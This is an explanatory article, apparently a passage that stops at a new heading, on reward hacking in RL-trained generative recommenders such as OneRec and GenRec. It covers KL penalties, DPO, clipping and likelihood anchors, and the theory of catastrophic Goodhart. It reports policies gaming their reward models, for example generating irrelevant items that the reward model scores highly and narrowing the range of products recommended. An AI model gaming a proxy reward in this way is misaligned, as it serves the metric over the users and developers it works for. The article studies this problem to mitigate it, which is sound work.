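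These runs apparently started from a general-purpose language model, since the best row in the table matches the result that Tan and colleagues report for a version that skipped supervised training. If so, their KL penalty held the policy near a model that had never learned from shopping logs, and the decline may be steeper than it would be from a supervised start. This limits what the experiment can show about systems like OneRec.

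The other limitation is that the exact-match reward and the test both measure agreement with the log. They can hardly disagree with each other, although both can differ from what a shopper would like. If someone bought one drill and would have been just as happy with another, the second drill scores zero. The semantic reward would give credit for the second drill, so the strictness of the test may explain part of the decline measured with that reward. But the hit rate fell to about a third of its value, which is probably too large a drop for strictness alone to explain.

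Tan and colleagues saw the same divergence without a separate reward model, in a variant of DPO that compares the logged item with several others at once. The gap in implicit reward between the logged item and the others behaved much like the semantic and collaborative rewards and did not track accuracy.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in LLM-based Recommendation* (2026) reports this pattern as a general problem in recommenders trained on preference data. The training objective keeps improving while recommendation quality stalls or gets worse. The paper traces this to training that focuses too narrowly on a small set of comparisons, which resembles Rafailov and colleagues' point that DPO's training pairs cover few of the possible outputs. Its remedy, SIRIUS, adds learning signals that help the model tell relevant items from irrelevant ones, and it improved recommendations on several benchmarks.

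Accuracy can also drop during preference training without reward hacking. In *Uncertainty-aware Generative Recommendation*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that standard preference optimization often left a recommender less accurate than its supervised baseline, even though these methods typically reward only the correct item and have no learned reward to exploit. They attribute the drop to penalizing all wrong answers equally, which gives the model noisy signals when it is unsure.

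Their alternative gives the correct item a reward of 1 and divides a total penalty of 1 among the wrong candidates in proportion to their probabilities. If three wrong candidates have probabilities of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, their rewards are −0.6, −0.3 and −0.1. Confident mistakes therefore receive larger penalties than tentative ones. Fan and colleagues report that the full method, which also puts more weight on difficult cases, prevented the decline.

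### The same accuracy from fewer items

A recommender can also keep its average accuracy while recommending fewer and fewer different items. In *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) started from a supervised policy, again a language model with half a billion parameters, and trained it with RL on SASRec's scores. They used a KL penalty with the same small coefficient as Tan and colleagues, 0.001. They then counted how many different products the policy ranked first across all test users.

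The table gives their results for Amazon beauty products, with 15,750 test users, 7,819 products and semantic IDs.

| Reward | Hit rate | Different products ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised policy) | 0.0851 | 1,317 |
| Random numbers | 0.0849 | 1,313 |
| Exact match plus ranking | 0.0876 | 1,659 |
| SASRec score | 0.0843 | 837 |
| Product's average SASRec score only | 0.0318 | 32 |
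| SASRec score minus the product's average | 0.0813 | 1,830 |

On beauty products, training on SASRec's scores cut the number of different products ranked first by 36%, while the hit rate didn't change significantly. On sports products, that number fell from 840 to 169, and the hit rate fell from 0.0473 to 0.0418. The losses were larger for users with less mainstream tastes. Among users whose hidden product was moderately popular, the hit rate fell by roughly 9% to 56%, depending on the catalogue and on how the model represented products as tokens.

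SASRec's own rankings are not narrow, since 3,407 different products came first for at least one user when it ranked the beauty catalogue directly. The random rewards had almost no effect, so the RL procedure alone doesn't narrow the recommendations either. To find the cause, Li and colleagues split each SASRec score into the product's average score over 4,000 sampled histories and the difference between that average and the current user's score. After training on the averages alone, 32 products came first for at least one user, compared with 1,830 after training on the differences alone.

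A likely reason is that a product's average score across users pushes the policy in the same direction for every user, while the rest of the score pushes it in different directions for different users and is harder to learn. Suppose SASRec gives a popular shampoo 0.9 for Ana and 0.7 for Ben, and gives a clay mask 0.4 for Ana and 0.6 for Ben. With these two candidates, OneRec's advantage formula gives the shampoo +1 and the mask −1 for both users, so Ben's slight preference counts as much as Ana's strong one. Subtracting each user's mean score corrects for how high that user's scores are overall, but not for how high a product scores across users.

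Li and colleagues propose subtracting each product's average instead. The averages are 0.8 for the shampoo and 0.5 for the mask. After subtraction, the shampoo scores +0.1 for Ana and −0.1 for Ben, and the mask scores −0.1 for Ana and +0.1 for Ben, so Ben now gets the mask.

But SASRec still predicted that Ben would prefer the shampoo, so the correction steers him toward a product with a lower predicted score. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction changes the reward itself. In their experiments, compared with training on the raw scores, the hit rate fell slightly on beauty products with semantic IDs and rose slightly in the other three settings, while the number of different products ranked first grew by a factor of 1.5 to 4.1.

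### Real feedback in place of predictions

One way to avoid problems with a reward model's predictions is to train on users' real reactions instead. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* gives two reasons for doing this. One is the computation needed to generate and score candidates. The other is that rewards defined by user feedback "can avoid the issue of reward hacking".

The new reward is the percentile of a clip's play time among the user's play times for earlier clips of the same length. If someone watched 24 seconds of a 30-second clip, and had watched 17 of 20 earlier clips of that length for 24 seconds or less, the clip scores 0.85. The top quarter of videos in each training batch gets an advantage of +1. Any video the user marked as disliked gets −1, and all others get 0.

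Recorded play time has no prediction errors, but it is still a proxy and has side effects. In the first A/B test, the developers compared the original OneRec with two policies that shared a reward and had about the same amount of training data. One was trained only on reactions to the old cascade's recommendations, while the other's data also included reactions to OneRec's own recommendations.

On the main app, the policy trained only on the old cascade's data raised watch time by 1.05% but lowered videos viewed by 0.90%, forwards by 2.16% and comments by 4.98%. On Kuaishou Lite, it lowered comments by 4.86%. Errors in a reward model can't have caused these declines, because this policy had no reward model.

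The policy that also learned from reactions to OneRec's own recommendations raised every measure on both apps, including comments on the main app by 6.39%. Its gain in watch time was smaller than the other policy's, at 0.65% against 1.05% on the main app and 0.10% against 0.40% on Kuaishou Lite. Its gain in app stay time was larger, at 0.23% against 0.17% and 0.35% against 0.16%, although only the gap on Kuaishou Lite exceeds 0.1 points. The other policy thus did better on watch time, the online measure closest to the reward, but worse on app stay time, which Kuaishou considers its most important metric. Reactions to another system's recommendations are probably a poor guide to how users will react to the new policy's own choices, which is a form of the extrapolation problem that real feedback was meant to solve.

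A second A/B test compared three sources of reward. The table gives the results on the main app, again relative to the original OneRec.

| Outcome | Reward model | User feedback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| App stay time | +0.27% | +0.30% | +0.28% |
| Watch time | +0.54% | +0.61% | +0.12% |
| Videos viewed | +0.51% | +0.65% | +0.65% |
| Likes | +6.55% | +2.44% | +7.01% |
| Follows | +7.27% | +2.01% | +8.46% |
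| Comments | +15.47% | +0.94% | +8.76% |
| Forwards | +12.02% | +0.80% | +5.27% |

The original OneRec also learned from a reward model, so the first column mostly reflects the new model architecture, and the comparison between columns is more useful. Training on user feedback beat training on the reward model on stay time by 0.03 points on the main app and 0.05 on Kuaishou Lite, both too small to count by Kuaishou's own standard. Training on the reward model did far better on likes, follows, comments and forwards on both apps. The policy trained on user feedback did not win clearly on what users actually did, as it should have if the other policy had been seriously exploiting the reward model's errors.

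Each policy did best on what its reward measured. The P-Score combines many kinds of engagement, while the feedback reward comes almost entirely from play time. The developers also conclude that different reward definitions produce different preferences in the model. Combining the two rewards kept most of the gains on interactions, but on Kuaishou Lite watch time fell 0.40% below the original OneRec.

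The two A/B tests also gave inconsistent results. The user-feedback column in the second test should match the arm of the first test that included OneRec's own data, because the developers describe the settings as the same. Yet comments on the main app rose by 6.39% in the first test and 0.94% in the second. Results for comments can evidently vary by several points between tests, which weakens any conclusion from a single drop of 5%. But the drop was almost the same size on both apps, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

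When the developers sent all requests from a 1% test group to the successor system, engagement rose strongly, with comments up 29% on the main app. Views of "cold-start" videos, which have little or no viewing history, fell by 44.7% on the main app and 36.7% on Kuaishou Lite. The architecture had changed too, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to the new reward. However, a reward based on recorded play time can't directly credit a video that no one has watched. As with Li and colleagues' shopping data, the average outcome held up while some kinds of item lost much of their audience.

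The developers list the reward as a limitation. It relies on a hand-written rule that links short-term watching to long-term value, and they would prefer the model to optimize long-term value directly.

### The missing curve

Plotting Gao and colleagues' curves for a recommender would require the proxy reward, the true reward and the KL divergence from the supervised policy at each strength of optimization. OneRec's view-through experiments supply the first two, if one accepts app stay time as the true reward, but not the KL divergence. The formula for best-of-n sampling can't be used to calculate it, because the formula assumes independent random draws and OneRec's beam search returns the model's most probable videos. Tan and colleagues tracked a reward and an outcome throughout training, but the outcome was only agreement with old logs.

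The true reward is harder to measure than the KL divergence, because a platform only learns how users react to the videos it shows them. As in the language-model experiments, a recommender team could treat a large ranking model as the gold standard and train smaller reward models on its scores. This would show how the smaller models' errors grow relative to the large model's scores, but not relative to users' actual reactions.

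Live tests could come closer. Kuaishou has run A/B tests on 1% of its traffic, so testing seven strengths, the number that Rafailov and colleagues tried, would take about 7%. But to locate the peak, the developers would have to go past it and deliberately give some users recommendations they expect to be worse. The curve would also still plot engagement, so it would miss the welfare gap.

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published such a curve for a deployed recommender, so developers choose anchor strength without a public estimate of where the peak is.

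## How do developers keep a recommender close to its supervised policy?

Some anchors add a penalty to the training objective, and some mix logged behaviour into the training data. Others limit the size of each update, and one acts only when the system serves recommendations. Developers often combine them. Anchors also differ in which changes they restrict most. One may strongly restrict promoting an item that the supervised policy almost never recommends, while another may barely restrict it.

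### The KL penalty

With a KL penalty, training maximizes the expected reward minus a charge for distance from the reference policy:

maximize E_π[R] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

R(i) is the reward for item i, and β is the price of one nat. For a single user, this problem has an exact solution. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation*, derive it for a recommender. The probabilities must sum to 1, so they add a multiplier λ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each π(i) to zero:

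R(i) − β · (ln(π(i)/π₀(i)) + 1) − λ = 0

Solving for π(i) gives

π*(i) = π₀(i) · exp(R(i)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(j) · exp(R(j)/β) over all items j and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy is therefore the reference policy with each probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

For any policy π, the objective equals β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The second term is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* maximizes the objective.

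Suppose that, in the three-video catalogue from the first section, the reward model scores the cooking lesson 0.2, the football highlights 0.3 and the prank clip 0.7.

| β | Cooking lesson | Football highlights | Prank clip | Expected reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
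| 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.60 |

The formula multiplies the odds between two items by exp(difference in reward / β). With β = 0.2, the odds of the prank clip against the cooking lesson grow by a factor of e^2.5, or about 12, from 0.4 to 4.9. Halving β squares this factor.

An item with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability, whatever its reward. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) shows, in an analysis of preference training, that bounded rewards also limit how much any other item can gain. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, no probability can grow by more than a factor of e^(1/β). With β = 0.2, that factor is 148, so an item that the reference policy recommends once in a million times can't exceed a probability of about 0.015%. With β = 0.05, the factor is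 485 million, which is too large to constrain that item.

Yang and colleagues also show that the penalty is equivalent to maximizing reward while keeping the KL divergence below a cap. In the table, a cap of 0.61 nats leads to the same policy as β = 0.2. However, the same β moves the policy by different amounts for different users. If another user's scores for the same three videos were 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55, β = 0.2 would move the policy by only 0.02 nats.

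*MiniOneRec* (Kong, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source system modelled on OneRec that predicts the next product in Amazon review histories. The developers start RL from the supervised model, generate 16 candidates per history with beam search, and subtract a KL penalty from the training objective. They keep the penalty's weight, β, constant for two passes through the data.

*LASAR* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recommender from Beihang University and Baidu that works through several internal reasoning steps before it names a product. Its objective uses three separate policies: the one in training, a slightly older copy that generates candidates, and a frozen reference policy used only to compute the KL penalty.

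Both systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which produces the advantages described in the first section. GRPO divides by the spread of a user's candidate scores, which weakens the link between β and the size of the rewards. Scores of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 become advantages of −1.2, 0 and +1.2, about as large as those for the first section's scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7. Training therefore pushes the policy almost as hard for a user with three nearly equal videos as for one with a clear favourite.

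The penalty weight can also be too small to matter. Tan and colleagues and Li and colleagues used 0.001. With a reward of 1 for the right product and 0 for the rest, the formula would multiply the right product's odds by e^1000 at that weight, so the optimal policy would barely depend on the reference. If a policy trained with this weight stays near its starting point, the small learning rate and short training are probably responsible, not the penalty.

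### Direct preference optimization

Rearranging the formula for π* gives the reward in terms of the policy:

R(i) = β · ln(π*(i)/π₀(i)) + β · ln Z

This is where DPO's implicit reward comes from, up to a constant that is the same for all of a user's items. DPO assumes that a user prefers item w to item l with probability σ(R(w) − R(l)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). In the difference, the constant cancels, which leaves the loss

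−ln σ( β · ln(π(w)/π₀(w)) − β · ln(π(l)/π₀(l)) ).

DPO's loss contains no KL term, but β still sets how far the policy moves from the supervised policy. Suppose users prefer one video to another 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. The loss is lowest when the policy has multiplied the supervised policy's odds of recommending the preferred video over the other by e, or about 2.7, if β = 1, and by e^10, or about 22,000, if β = 0.1. Kang notes that if optimization is exact, DPO produces the same policy as fitting a reward model to the preferences and then applying the formula for π*.

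This equivalence holds only if the less preferred session sometimes wins. In the first OneRec, Deng and colleagues use the reward model to pick both sessions in each pair, so the same one of any two sessions always wins. The loss therefore keeps shrinking as the gap between the two sessions' log-probabilities widens, and no finite gap minimizes it. β only determines how soon the gradient fades.

Their reference policy also changes each round. Training starts from the previous round's model and uses it as π₀, so β ties the new policy to that model rather than to the supervised one.

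Recommenders usually have one item that the user chose and many that they didn't. Softmax DPO, a variant for recommenders, compares the chosen item with several others at once. Its loss is the negative logarithm of

(π(w)/π₀(w))^β / Σ (π(j)/π₀(j))^β,

where the sum runs over the chosen item w and the others in the comparison. With a single alternative, it reduces to ordinary DPO. The expression comes from the standard model of a choice among several options, which Kang also uses, with the implied reward in place of the real one.

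Kong and colleagues trained a softmax DPO baseline with three alternatives and β = 0.1. The softmax expression in the loss starts at 25%. If the policy then doubles the probability of the chosen item and halves that of each alternative, the expression rises to 57% with β = 1 but only to 28% with β = 0.1. With β = 0.1, the loss therefore keeps pushing the policy almost as hard as at the beginning.

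In both versions, β affects only the items in the comparison. The loss only weakly constrains where the rest of the probability goes, as Rafailov and colleagues found for DPO.

### Supervised training alongside RL

The *OneRec Technical Report* explains in one sentence why the second version of OneRec replaced the KL penalty: the supervised loss, which runs alongside RL, keeps the model stable. Supervised training uses the live stream of user data at a reduced learning rate, while RL uses a small sample of the same users. The first OneRec had already combined the two by adding a weighted DPO loss to the supervised loss on 1% of its samples.

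The supervised loss is a form of KL divergence too. Let D(i) be the share of item i in the logged data for a given kind of user. The loss is the average of −ln π(i) over the logged items, and

−Σ D(i) · ln π(i) = KL(D ‖ π) + a constant.

The constant depends only on the logs. Training can't change it, so lowering the supervised loss lowers the KL divergence between the logged behaviour and the policy. Compared with the KL penalty, this divergence uses the logs instead of the reference policy and takes the two distributions in the opposite order.

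JD, a Chinese online retailer, uses a narrower version of the same idea. Zou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GenRec*, train the recommender on JD's homepage feed to maximize

(reward term) + α · (average of ln π(v) over items v that the user clicked or ordered).

The reward term raises or lowers the probability of each generated product in proportion to its advantage. Unlike the versions of GRPO above, it does not limit the size of an update, so stability depends on the second term and the learning rate. Zou and colleagues say their second term differs from standard KL penalties because it ties the policy to what users did.

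GenRec's second term also differs from its supervised stage, which trains the model to reproduce a whole page of results, including products that the user saw but didn't click. During RL, the anchor includes only the clicks and orders, so it no longer trains the policy to reproduce products that the old system showed without success.

GenRec also uses logged behaviour in the reward. A generated product that the user clicked or ordered receives the highest reward in its group. In the earlier example with scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, a click on the first item would raise its score to 0.7 and its advantage from −0.9 to +0.7. A low score from the reward model then can't steer the policy away from a product the user evidently wanted. A second rule sets the reward to zero for any product whose relevance score falls below a threshold, because the policy had learned to generate valid but irrelevant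 products that the reward model scored highly.

### Two directions of KL divergence

Whether the policy or the reference comes first in the formula determines which changes are expensive. Suppose training raises one item to a probability of 10% and takes that probability from all other items in proportion. If the reference policy gives the item one chance in a million, the KL penalty counts

KL(π ‖ π₀) = 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.000001) + 0.9 · ln 0.9 = 1.15 − 0.09 = 1.06 nats.

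A likelihood anchor, such as OneRec's supervised loss or GenRec's second term, counts the opposite direction. If the logs match the reference policy, the item hardly appears in them, and nearly all of the cost comes from the other items, which have each lost a tenth of their probability:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) ≈ ln(1/0.9) = 0.105 nats.

| Item's probability under the reference policy | Cost under the KL penalty (nats) | Cost under a likelihood anchor (nats) |
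|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 1 in a million | 1.06 | 0.105 |
| 1 in a billion | 1.75 | 0.105 |

The KL penalty grows without limit as the promoted item becomes less familiar, but the likelihood anchor's penalty levels off because it depends on how much probability the familiar items lose and hardly at all on which items gain it.

The comparison reverses when training removes a familiar item. Cutting an item's probability from 10% to one in a million incurs a penalty of 0.105 nats under the KL penalty and 1.06 nats under a likelihood anchor. A likelihood anchor therefore protects well against forgetting what users already like, but much less well against reward hacking, which tends to happen on items with few user reactions in the reward model's training data.

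The same method that gave π* shows how large the difference can be. Maximizing E_π[R] + α · Σ D(i) · ln π(i) leads to

π(i) = α · D(i) / (λ − R(i)),

where λ is slightly larger than the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to 1. As an item's reward approaches λ, the denominator approaches zero, so even an item that is nearly absent from the logs can receive a large share.

Suppose the catalogue has a fourth video, an odd clip that the reference policy recommends once in a million times and that the reward model wrongly scores at 0.9. With β and α both at 0.2, the trained policy recommends the odd clip about once in 100,000 times under the KL penalty, but 56% of the time under the likelihood anchor. Under the anchor, the prank clip gets 20%, the cooking lesson 14% and the football highlights 10%.

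Real training would rarely reach that extreme, because OneRec's RL acts only on the 512 candidates that the policy generates for a user, and a one-in-a-million clip would seldom be among them. The policy could still reach it gradually, because similar videos share their first tokens. Training that promotes a common video also makes similar but rarer videos more likely, and eventually some of them appear among the candidates.

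OneRec's developers saw probability shift toward outputs that appear in no log. When an update lowers the probability of a poorly rated video, most of the freed probability goes to the model's current top output. The token probabilities of some real videos then fall to the level of token combinations that match no video. After RL began, more than half of the generated sequences matched nothing in the catalogue.

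The developers added a *format reward* to correct this. It picks a few generated sequences at random and gives an advantage of 1 to those that correspond to a real video. It discards the others, because a negative advantage would cause the same leak again.

### Clipped updates

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the RL algorithm long used for chat models, limits how much a single batch of candidates can change the policy. GRPO inherited this *clipping*. Let w be the ratio between an item's probability under the current policy and its probability under the older copy that generated it, and let A be its advantage. Training maximizes

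min( w · A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ),

where clip replaces any ratio outside the range by the nearest end of the range. With ε = 0.2, a common choice, an item with a positive advantage stops contributing once its probability has grown by 20%. An item with a negative advantage stops contributing once its probability has fallen by 20%.

The size of the update has no limit when an item has a negative advantage but its probability has risen since the older copy generated it, perhaps because training promoted similar items. If the probability rose from 0.001 to 0.005, the ratio w is 5, and the update that pushes it down is five times as strong as normal. The *OneRec Technical Report* identifies such ratios as a cause of exploding updates.

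OneRec's variant, Early Clipped GRPO (ECPO), replaces the old probability in the ratio by

max( π(i)/(1 + ε + δ), π_old(i) ),

and treats that value as a constant during the update. The ratio then can't exceed 1 + ε + δ. The developers set δ to 0.1, so with ε = 0.2 the ratio in the example drops from 5 to 1.3. The item still loses probability, but at a controlled rate. For items with positive advantages, nothing changes.

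Clipping makes training steadier but doesn't limit how far the policy can move from the supervised one in total. It limits change relative to the copy of the policy that generated the candidates, and OneRec replaces that copy every 1,000 steps. If an item's probability can grow 20% per round, it can go from one in a million to 10% in 64 rounds, or 64,000 steps. Kong and colleagues clip the ratio of each token instead of each item. A product in their system has three tokens, so its probability can grow by 1.2³, or 73%, per round, and the same increase would take only 22 rounds. Even within a round, clipping isn't a strict cap, because updates for one item change the probabilities of others.

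### Reward guidance at serving time

The formula for π* uses only the reference probabilities and the rewards, so a recommender can apply it without RL. Yang and colleagues do this for live-stream recommendations at Kuaishou. They train the generator only on logged behaviour and add a small network that predicts how users will respond. This network takes the generator's internal states as input, but training it does not change the generator.

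When the system builds a recommendation token by token, it ranks each possible next token j by

ln P(j) + R(j)/β,

where P(j) is the generator's probability. This is the logarithm of π* without ln Z, which is the same for all tokens and so doesn't affect the ranking. To put the two terms on a comparable scale, Yang and colleagues define R as the logarithm of the odds of a positive response, ln(r/(1 − r)), where r is the predicted probability of, for example, a click.

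Suppose one token has a generation probability of 5% and a predicted click rate of 2%, and another has 1% and 10%. The first is five times as likely to be generated, but the second has 5.4 times the odds of a click. With β = 1, the second token scores slightly higher. With β = 2, the ratio of click odds is reduced to its square root, 2.3, so the first token scores higher. Kuaishou can change β or switch to another objective while the system is running, without retraining the generator.

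The reward never updates the generator, so its influence can't build up over training steps as it can in a clipped RL run. The search also shortlists tokens by generation probability alone and computes rewards only for those on the list, so it can't select a token whose generation probability is too low, however high its reward. This cut-off is stricter than the KL penalty, under which a large enough reward can raise the probability of any item with a positive reference probability.

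The method is less exact than the formula suggests, for two reasons. The formula is optimal for each token given the tokens before it, but not necessarily for whole items. Also, beam search returns the highest-scoring items instead of sampling from π*. In the table at the start of this section, the policy for β = 0.5 gives the prank clip a probability of 0.39 and is only 0.09 nats from the reference policy. That clip is the policy's most likely video, so a system that showed only the top video would show it every time and would be 1.6 nats from the reference.

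A KL divergence measured on the model's probabilities can understate how much the feed has changed. This problem isn't specific to reward guidance, since OneRec, MiniOneRec and GenRec all serve recommendations with beam search.

### What the anchor preserves

An anchor also carries over its developers' choices about which data to train on. OneRec, for example, removes the shorter half of viewing sessions. Suppose cooking lessons make up 40% of the videos in the shorter sessions and 20% in the longer ones, and both halves contain equally many videos. Cooking lessons then made up 30% of the videos users saw, but the supervised loss holds the policy to 20%. If someone opened the app, found a recipe and left after a minute, that session was probably removed.

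The reference point therefore differs from the feed that users had before, because it already favours watch time before the reward model has any effect. A stronger anchor of this kind would hold the policy more firmly to that preference. GenRec's anchor similarly favours clicks and purchases, since a product that a user looked at and sensibly decided not to buy adds nothing to it.

The table sorts the systems by anchor and by whether the anchor point stays fixed. None of them sets a hard cap on the total KL divergence from the supervised policy.

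| System | Anchor | Reference point | Frozen or moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniOneRec | KL penalty with constant β, clipped updates | A reference model | Not specified |
| LASAR | KL penalty, clipped updates | A separate reference model | Frozen |
| First OneRec (Deng and colleagues) | DPO plus supervised loss | The previous round's model, and logged sessions | Moving |
| Second OneRec (*OneRec Technical Report*) | Supervised loss alongside RL, ECPO | The live log, without the shorter half of sessions | Moving |
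| GenRec | Likelihood of clicked and ordered products, no clipping | Logged clicks and orders | Fixed one-month log in the published experiments |
| Reward-guided decoding (Yang and colleagues) | KL-optimal formula at serving time | The generator, trained on logs | Unaffected by the reward, but moves if the generator trains on new logs |

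## What can a limit on KL divergence rule out?

If a developer caps the KL divergence from the supervised policy at K nats for each recommendation, the cap limits how often any given kind of recommendation can appear, no matter how wrong the reward model is.

### A ceiling on rare outcomes

Take an outcome that depends only on the video shown, such as "the video promotes a gambling site". Let p be its probability under the reference policy and q its probability under the trained policy. Now sort the catalogue into gambling videos and all others, and compare only the group totals. This can't raise the KL divergence, because it ignores any reshuffling within a group. What remains is the KL divergence between two biased coins, so

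q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ K.

The left side grows as q rises above p, so the inequality caps q. If p is 0.1%, a KL limit of 0.1 nats lets q reach about 3.7%, and a limit of 1 nat lets it reach about 22%.

| Probability under the reference policy | Ceiling at 0.01 nats | At 0.1 nats | At 1 nat | At 5 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.7% | 8.1% | 36% | No limit |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 3.7% | 22% | 80% |
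| 1 in a million | 0.2% | 1.2% | 9.5% | 41% |

A policy can reach the ceiling exactly by multiplying the probability of every gambling video by q/p and reducing all other probabilities in proportion. An outcome that the reference policy never produces stays impossible under any finite limit. Making an outcome certain requires a KL divergence of at least ln(1/p) nats, where p is its probability under the reference policy. For a one-in-100 outcome that is 4.6 nats, so a limit of 5 nats doesn't restrict its probability at all.

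Rarity gives limited protection. At 1 nat, an outcome that is a thousand times rarer has a ceiling a little under half as high. Common outcomes get almost no protection. If a fifth of the reference policy's recommendations are harmful, a limit of 0.1 nats lets the new policy double that share to about 40%. If K is an average over users, the ceiling still holds for the overall share of recommendations, but the policy can concentrate most of the divergence on a minority of users.

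The proof requires the trained policy to be the first argument of the KL divergence. A likelihood anchor limits the divergence in the opposite direction, so the trained policy can give a very rare outcome a probability of up to about 1 − e^(−K), however rare that outcome is under the supervised policy. This maximum is 9.5% when K is 0.1 nats and 63% when K is 1 nat.

### Rare recommendations with enormous rewards

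Limiting how often an event happens doesn't limit the average reward if a rare event can earn an arbitrarily large reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out when this makes a KL limit ineffective. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and the answer depends on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

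If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, policies within any limit on KL divergence, however small, can have arbitrarily high average proxy reward. If it is light-tailed, a finite limit on KL divergence also bounds the gain in average proxy reward, and the largest possible gain shrinks to zero as the limit does.

Suppose the reference policy earns a reward above t with probability 1/t³, which is a heavy tail, and training raises that probability to 1/t. The average reward then rises by about 1 or more, because the policy now earns at least t with probability 1/t. The last column repeats the calculation for a light tail, where the original probability is e^(−t).

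| Reward threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL cost with a heavy tail (nats) | KL cost with a light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 1.00 |

The KL divergence is roughly the new probability times the logarithm of its ratio to the old one. With the heavy tail, that logarithm rises only from 9 to 28 over the three rows, while the new probability falls by a factor of 10,000. With the light tail, the logarithm grows as fast as t does, which cancels the fall in the new probability.

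Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the reference policy nearly all the time, so its true reward stays close to the reference policy's, while its proxy reward can be arbitrarily high. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. Replacing the KL cap with a KL penalty doesn't help, because the normalizing sum Z in the formula for the KL-optimal policy is infinite in this case, and no optimal policy exists at any β.

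These theorems show that such policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under a plain penalty the reward and the KL divergence would more likely both grow, so the true reward could grow too. They are more pessimistic about a fixed cap. A policy at its cap can make its hacks more extreme only if it also makes them rarer or lowers the quality of its other outputs, and once the proxy reward is large, it loses less by giving up quality. They argue this from a toy model and did not test it by training a policy.

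One study tested two reward models for heavy tails, one based on a language model with 1.4 billion parameters (Pythia) and one with 7 billion (Starling). Pythia's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were close to a normal distribution, which has a light tail. So were Starling's scores for 16,000 short texts written by a Llama chat model. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with an outlier that could point to a heavy tail.

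Random samples rarely reach the extremes, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that Starling scored as highly as possible. The best one was so improbable under the chat model that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from it, yet would raise average reward by only about 0.026. That is very little reward for so much divergence, as we would expect if the reward has a light tail. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out better ones.

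### Which tail does a recommender have?

The theorem about heavy tails applies only to rewards that can grow without limit, so it doesn't cover a policy trained on the predicted view-through rate, which is a probability and can't exceed 1. For any reward between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the rise in average reward over the supervised policy to √(K/2), where K is the KL divergence between the two policies in nats. At K = 0.1, the limit is about 0.22.

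That is a loose limit compared with the gains recommender teams look for. With 128 videos per request, RL raised OneRec's predicted view-through rate by about 0.015. The inequality would allow a rise of that size at a KL divergence of 0.0004 nats, and it doesn't show whether the rise is real.

Kang's limit on how much the KL-optimal policy can raise any probability can be stricter. However, it applies only to the exact optimum, and it does not hold if training rescales the rewards, as GRPO does.

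Raw watch time and lifetime value, the total a customer will ever spend, may be heavy-tailed because a few people watch for hours or spend thousands, although watch time cannot exceed 24 hours a day. Suppose a reward model predicts an average lifetime value of $5, but wrongly predicts $50,000 for a recommendation that the supervised policy makes once in a million times. A policy that makes it once in a thousand times raises the predicted average to about $55. Its KL divergence from the supervised policy is only 0.006 nats, which few KL limits would rule out.

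Developers can remove extreme values, and several already do. OneRec-V2, for example, reduces play time to +1, 0 or −1. The original OneRec bounds its advantages by dividing by the standard deviation. If one of 512 candidates has an enormous score and the rest are equal, its advantage is 22.6, however large its score was. The other 511 all get about −0.04, so their advantages don't show which of them the user would prefer.

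Bounding a reward can also distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system, which would lose its incentive to pay attention to huge gains and losses if its reward were bounded. Similarly, a shop that capped its recommender's reward at $100 per order would give the same reward for selling a $1,000 sofa as for selling a $100 lamp.

### Errors that depend on what the user wants

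Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward and the error are light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true reward has no upper limit, then loosening the KL penalty makes the true reward grow without limit. Under these conditions, over-optimization wouldn't happen, yet Gao and colleagues measured it repeatedly. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors in those experiments were not independent of the true reward.

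Independence would mean that knowing how much someone truly values a video tells you nothing about the reward model's error on it. Errors that average zero at every level of true value are not enough, as an example from the same paper shows. The true reward is normal with standard deviation 1, and the error has standard deviation 2 if the true reward lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. Excellent outputs with a proxy reward above 6 have a probability of about one in a billion. Mediocre outputs that score this high through a large positive error are about a million times more common, so selecting harder on the proxy reward leaves the average true reward near zero.

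Something similar seems plausible in a feed. People click on a video with a misleading title and then regret it, so a reward model trained on clicks overrates the video because the clicks don't reflect their disappointment. The model also makes larger errors on new videos, which have few recorded reactions.

### Budgets add up over a session

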